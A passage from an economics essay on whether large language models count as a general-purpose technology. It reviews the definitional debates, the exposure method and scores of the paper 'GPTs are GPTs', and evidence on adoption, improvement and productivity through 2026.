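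Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, reply that the theory allows special-purpose inventions to be important. They exclude the pen because it has close substitutes, and having no close substitutes is one of their six characteristics of a general-purpose technology. The technology must also start out crude, find wide application, evolve together with a cluster of supporting technologies, and make many further inventions possible, including some that transform the economy and often politics and society.

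The rule about substitutes excludes pens, but it is harder to apply to steam. Devine describes American manufacturers before 1870 choosing between steam and water power largely on cost, location and season, without redesigning their factories. In mills, then, steam had a close substitute and led to little of the reorganisation that electricity did. Its place on the list must rest more on its use in railways and ships.

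Writers also disagree about what counts as general. Ding and Dafoe distinguish the range of industries that use a technology from the variety of things they do with it. A screw has a wide range of users, but they all use it to fasten things together. Bekar and colleagues accept a technology with a single broad use if most of the economy relies on it and it has the other characteristics, so they include the three-masted sailing ship and the aeroplane. Ding and Dafoe leave aircraft out, and note that Field found them on none of the lists he surveyed. After seeing a list that included the waterwheel, lasers and the factory system, David and Wright worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand" and doubted that history had been long enough for so many revolutions.

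Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies have all three of the original properties to some degree. Bekar and colleagues agree, but point out that economists also find it useful to talk about capital-intensive industries without an exact dividing line. That is fair, but a category with vague edges still has to help explain something, and its defenders disagree about whether economic impact belongs in the definition. Jovanovic and Rousseau require a "protracted aggregate impact" on the economy. Bekar and colleagues reject this requirement because it would settle by definition a question that economists ought to investigate. Their example is the laser, which shops, hospitals and astronomers all use, but which fitted into the existing economy without much disruption. They add that a slowdown followed by a surge was inevitable only in some early models, which relied on assumptions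 such as just one general-purpose technology existing at a time. Their position is more careful, but it gives up the prediction of a slowdown and then a surge, which made the idea so attractive as an answer to Solow.

Attempts to test whether particular technologies are general-purpose have not settled much. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas compared patents and found that later inventions in other fields cited electrical patents less widely than, for example, chemical ones. They concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions. Bekar and colleagues object, convincingly, that the inventor of a vacuum cleaner has no reason to cite electricity, and that the study had to omit computers and communications for lack of data. They also argue that evidence can prove that something is a general-purpose technology but can hardly ever prove that it isn't, since further research might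 always find a missing characteristic. This is less convincing, because a label that can hardly ever be ruled out isn't very informative.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's argument about research incentives depends less on the label. Two users are enough to produce both externalities, as in the example above, whether or not historians would put the technology on a list. The argument also implies that a dollar of research on the general-purpose technology should yield more in total than a dollar spent in any one application sector, and that the complementarity should weaken as the technology's era ends. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proposed a regression to test this but did not estimate it. Estimating it would first require identifying most of the application sectors and finding out what each spent on research.

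## "GPTs are GPTs": are language models a general-purpose technology?

Few records show what application sectors spend on research, so before ChatGPT, economists who wanted to classify AI used evidence that was easier to get, mainly academic papers, job advertisements and patents.

In *Deep learning, deep change*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) used about 131,000 computer science papers from a preprint archive to test whether deep learning is a general-purpose technology. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, underlies most modern AI. Its share of the papers rose from 3 per cent before 2012 to 15 per cent afterwards. It grew in virtually every branch of computer science, and in most branches deep learning papers were over-represented among the highly cited ones. Klinger and colleagues concluded that it was a general-purpose technology. But spread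 across computer science research does not establish spread across the wider economy, in places such as hospitals and farms, and they conceded that citations might measure attention more than later invention.

Job advertisements give a closer view of the wider economy. In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) compared 21 emerging technologies in online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019. They measured how evenly demand for each technology spread across industries, how many of the advertisements were for research jobs, and how evenly those research jobs spread across industries. Machine learning ranked at or near the top, along with related skills such as data mining. The spread of research jobs is probably the best of these measures of innovational complementarity, since an industry that hires researchers who know machine learning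 presumably wants to invent something with it. Goldfarb and colleagues called the cluster only "relatively likely" to be general-purpose, because a ranking has no threshold for deciding which technologies qualify.

The first difficulty with patents is deciding which ones are about AI. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, compared four ways of identifying them. The smallest set had about 67,000 patents and the largest 595,000, and all four methods agreed on only 1.36 per cent of the total. Yet every set showed the growth, breadth and links to other technologies expected of a general-purpose technology. The finding may be robust, but the tests may also be fairly easy to pass, since other proposed general-purpose technologies did about as well, though the average US patent did worse.

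Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence’s New Clothes*, thought that calling AI a general-purpose technology was premature and probably wrong. In their view, AI had many uses, but few industries used it much. In 2019, AI jobs made up 2.4 per cent of job advertisements in the American information sector, the highest share of any sector. In a Census Bureau survey covering 2017, fewer than 3 per cent of firms were using or testing machine learning. They also thought AI had close substitutes, because a company can still analyse its sales without it.

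Their other objection, which doesn't depend on adoption figures, is that a general-purpose technology is supposed to be a single thing that many industries buy, whereas AI needs algorithms, chips and data to improve together, and its users want different improvements. Carmakers want accurate algorithms and chips that use less battery power, while the health industry wants algorithms that doctors can understand, as well as access to medical records. Vannuccini and Prytkova therefore preferred to describe AI as a large technical system, a concept that other scholars had applied to telecommunications, and they kept this view in the 2024 version of *Artificial Intelligence’s new clothes*. The description seems accurate, but it fits electricity too. Factory motors were useless without generators and power lines, so if belonging to a system disqualified a technology, it would also disqualify electricity,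 the standard example of a general-purpose technology.

### How the paper measured exposure

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) considered large language models (LLMs) rather than AI in general. Three of its four authors had OpenAI affiliations. The study started from O*NET, a database that lists 19,265 tasks for 1,016 occupations in the United States. For example, one of an online merchant's tasks is to email customers to confirm their orders. The study also used the database's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are less specific than tasks and can be shared by several occupations.

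A task is "exposed" if an LLM, alone or with added software, could at least halve the time a worker needs for it without lowering the quality. Raters labelled a task E1 if the LLM could do this alone, through an interface such as ChatGPT. They labelled it E2 if the LLM could not do this alone but software built on top of it could. They labelled all other tasks E0.

The instructions assumed a model that could take in only 2,000 words and had no information about the past year. Summarising a long report was therefore E2, as were tasks that required the model to handle images. It was enough for E2 that such software was "easy to imagine", which is a low bar. In one worked example, negotiating a contract is E2 because both parties could write down their positions and have an LLM resolve the differences. According to the instructions, many people would first have to accept this way of negotiating.

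Eloundou and colleagues labelled the plainly physical activities themselves. Contractors experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models labelled the other activities and some of the tasks. An early version of GPT-4 separately labelled every task, using instructions that the researchers had adjusted slightly to bring its answers closer to human ones.

Eloundou and colleagues then calculated three scores for each occupation. The lowest, α, is the share of tasks labelled E1. The highest, ζ, is the share labelled either E1 or E2. The middle score, β, counts each E2 task as half a task because someone still has to invest in the software.

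Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, and raters label two of them E1, four E2 and four E0. Then α is 0.2, β is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and ζ is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. None of these is an estimate of the time saved. If the tasks originally took equal time and each exposed task now took exactly half as long, the LLM alone would save a tenth of the working week, or three-tenths with all the imagined software.

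### What the raters found

The table gives average scores across occupations, where tasks that O*NET classifies as central to a job count double. The last two columns compare human raters' labels with GPT-4's.

| Score | Formula | Ten-task example | Human mean | GPT-4 mean | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | E1 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 80.8% | 0.22 |
| β | E1 + 0.5·E2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 65.6% | 0.59 |
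| ζ | E1 + E2 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 82.1% | 0.65 |

The best-known results use β. About 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent were in occupations with more than half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on how one treats software that did not yet exist. By the human labels, it falls to 3 per cent if only E1 tasks count and rises to 49 per cent if E2 tasks count in full. *GPTs are GPTs* makes this contrast its main result in the 2024 version, published in *Science*. With only a simple interface, LLMs could affect more than half the tasks in 1.8 per cent of jobs, but with current and likely future software the figure rises to just over 46 per cent.

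Higher-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, and interpreters, survey researchers and writers scored near the top. Neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including dishwashers and roofers' helpers, which were both on Nilsson's sample list for his employment test. An LLM that can't help with those jobs fails Nilsson's test for human-level AI, but it could still be a general-purpose technology in the economic sense, which only requires it to be useful in most sectors, not in every job.

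For α, human raters and GPT-4 agreed 80.8 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. Agreement can be high despite a weak correlation because E1 was a rare label. Human raters gave it to about 15 per cent of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14 per cent, so even if each had chosen tasks at random, they would have agreed about 75 per cent of the time, mostly on tasks that neither chose. The agreement rate implies that only about 5 per cent of all tasks received E1 from both. GPT-4 therefore agreed with roughly one in three of the human raters' E1 labels, and the two reached nearly the same average by choosing largely different tasks.

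They agreed much better on ζ, which counts E1 and E2 equally. Judging whether an LLM could ever speed up a task was apparently easier than judging whether it already could without extra software. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than the α score of any one occupation.

### From exposure to the label

Eloundou and colleagues argue from three premises, which correspond to the three properties economists usually require of a general-purpose technology: LLMs keep improving, they can affect work throughout the economy, and they lead people to create complementary inventions. In the introduction, Eloundou and colleagues treat these characteristics as implying that LLMs are general-purpose technologies, but in the abstract they claim only that LLMs "exhibit traits" of them.

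"GPTs are GPTs" relies on other people's research for evidence that LLMs are improving. Its own evidence for pervasiveness is exposure, a judgment about what LLMs could do. The paper acknowledges that it does not systematically study adoption, and that trust, cost, regulation and habit would all affect adoption. It does not forecast when adoption would happen, or try to separate tasks in which an LLM would help a worker from those in which it would replace one.

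"GPTs are GPTs" also acknowledges weaknesses in its labels. The contractors knew LLMs well but mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to, and the group was not occupationally diverse. The 50 per cent threshold was somewhat arbitrary. Barbers scored as surprisingly exposed because the scores gave little weight to how important each task was to the job. Most seriously, if a job is more than a list of separable tasks, the exposure analysis "would largely be invalidated".

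Their best reply to the complaint about adoption is that some properties of a general-purpose technology can be assessed earlier than others. In 2023 nobody could have measured decades of adoption, but it was possible to check whether LLMs were useful only in a small group of similar occupations. They could have turned out to be that narrow, but they didn't. Goldfarb and colleagues add a practical reason not to wait. By the time patent citations can settle the matter, managers have already made the decisions that the label might have informed.

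Whether that reply is enough depends on the definition. In their 1995 article, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg required "the potential for pervasive use". By 2010, as Goldfarb and colleagues quote him, Bresnahan wrote that a general-purpose technology "is widely used". Exposure scores are good evidence that a technology has the potential for pervasive use, but they can't establish that it is widely used.

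### Improvement and use since 2023

The premise about improvement has held up best. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the evaluation non-profit METR, measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. By November 2026 it had reached as much as 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

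Most of these tasks involve software, though, and a general-purpose technology has to improve for its other users too. Progress is less impressive where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A law firm or a school may have more work that is hard to check than a software company does, so the doubling time is a poor guide to how fast LLMs are improving for those users.

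AI adoption has grown substantially since Vannuccini and Prytkova's figures were collected. Census Bureau figures reported in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, and over 60 per cent do in computing and publishing. The survey about 2017 asked about particular technologies, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the difference in wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

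Their distinction between having many uses and being widely used still matters. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy an email every few months counts towards the first figure. These surveys cover AI in general, so they probably overstate the use of LLMs somewhat. On the whole, they support the claim that AI is spreading across sectors, but give much weaker support to the claim that most sectors depend on it.

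### Is imagined software complementary innovation?

Eloundou and colleagues support the third premise with the gap between α and ζ. Across all tasks, the gap is 0.32 by the human labels and 0.42 by GPT-4's, so they suggest that software built on LLMs might add more than twice as much exposure as LLMs create alone.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because innovational complementarity concerns the return on users' own research, and the gap only counts tasks for which raters could imagine helpful software. The gap doesn't show what that software would cost, who would build it, or whether a better LLM would make the software more worth building.

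The gap between α and ζ, the supposed sign of complementary innovation, can shrink when a model improves, even though the improvement may give users more reason to invent things with it. The raters' instructions limited the model to 2,000 words, so summarising a longer document was E2. For a later model that can read the whole document, the same task is E1. If two of the four E2 tasks in the ten-task example changed in this way, α would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 while ζ stayed at 0.6, and the gap would halve.

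Eloundou and colleagues had better evidence in a few actual products. Casetext had built legal research tools on LLMs, and GitHub Copilot helped programmers write code. ChatGPT was partly a change of interface. Programmers already had access to versions of the underlying model, but use soared only after OpenAI gave the public a chat window. These cases show that fairly simple additions can make an LLM much more useful. But OpenAI supplied the technology, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory is about research by the industries that buy it. A few successful products also don't show whether the return on such research has risen.

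In November 2026 METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was running about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Even if the estimate is right, it has a similar limitation because it concerns a supplier that has become more productive at improving its own product. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, z has become cheaper to raise. A higher return on T would have to show up among the users, perhaps as drug companies or carmakers getting more from each dollar of research when they have a better AI model.

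Vannuccini and Prytkova would say that this comparison misses AI's ability to take part in invention directly, for example by searching through possible drugs or materials. Electric motors made it worthwhile to redesign factories but could not help design them. This seems to be a real difference from earlier general-purpose technologies. It makes the third property more plausible for AI, but it isn't a measurement of that property.

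### Productivity and the pace of change

Economic forecasts now use exposure scores as inputs, so the scores are easily mistaken for evidence of economic effects. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Eloundou and colleagues' classification of tasks to estimate that about 42 per cent of jobs are potentially exposed, then combines exposure with estimates of how much AI saves the businesses that adopt it. Because the projection assumes the scores are right, it can't confirm them. It also defines an exposed job as one in which generative AI could automate at least half the activities, whereas Eloundou and colleagues warned that AI could halve the time a task takes without automating it.

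A proper check would compare the scores with what later happened in exposed jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues tried this in 2020, using job advertisements and an earlier kind of exposure score. According to Vannuccini and Prytkova, the study found "no discernible impact" on employment or wages across occupations or industries. It predates ChatGPT, so it is little evidence about LLMs, but it shows that jobs can be highly exposed and still change very little visibly.

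Productivity figures are not much more decisive so far. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock market boom. This increase comes mostly from spending on AI and from people feeling richer because of it, which would happen for a while even if the data centres turned out to be useless. Furman described the signs of productivity gains from AI itself as "debatable and not large".

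Jovanovic and Rousseau require a large economic impact before using the label, so by their standard it is too early to apply it to language models. Bekar and colleagues' definition has no such requirement. Small gains after four years are also compatible with a delay like the one seen with electricity.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology" but expect the speed of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. Two of them had described electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Eloundou and colleagues partly agree, since they expected the economic effect of LLMs to keep growing even if nobody improved the models further.

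Kapoor and colleagues present their view as a founding thesis of a new research organisation, not as a finding, but it could be tested. If they are right, firms that reorganise their work around LLMs should outperform equally exposed firms that only buy subscriptions, much as factories gained more from a new layout than from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. *Extending “GPTs Are GPTs” to Firms* (Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, 2025) provides exposure scores for individual firms, which could be used to find equally exposed firms to compare. It would be harder to measure the reorganisation and to rule out that the firms that attempted it were already better run.
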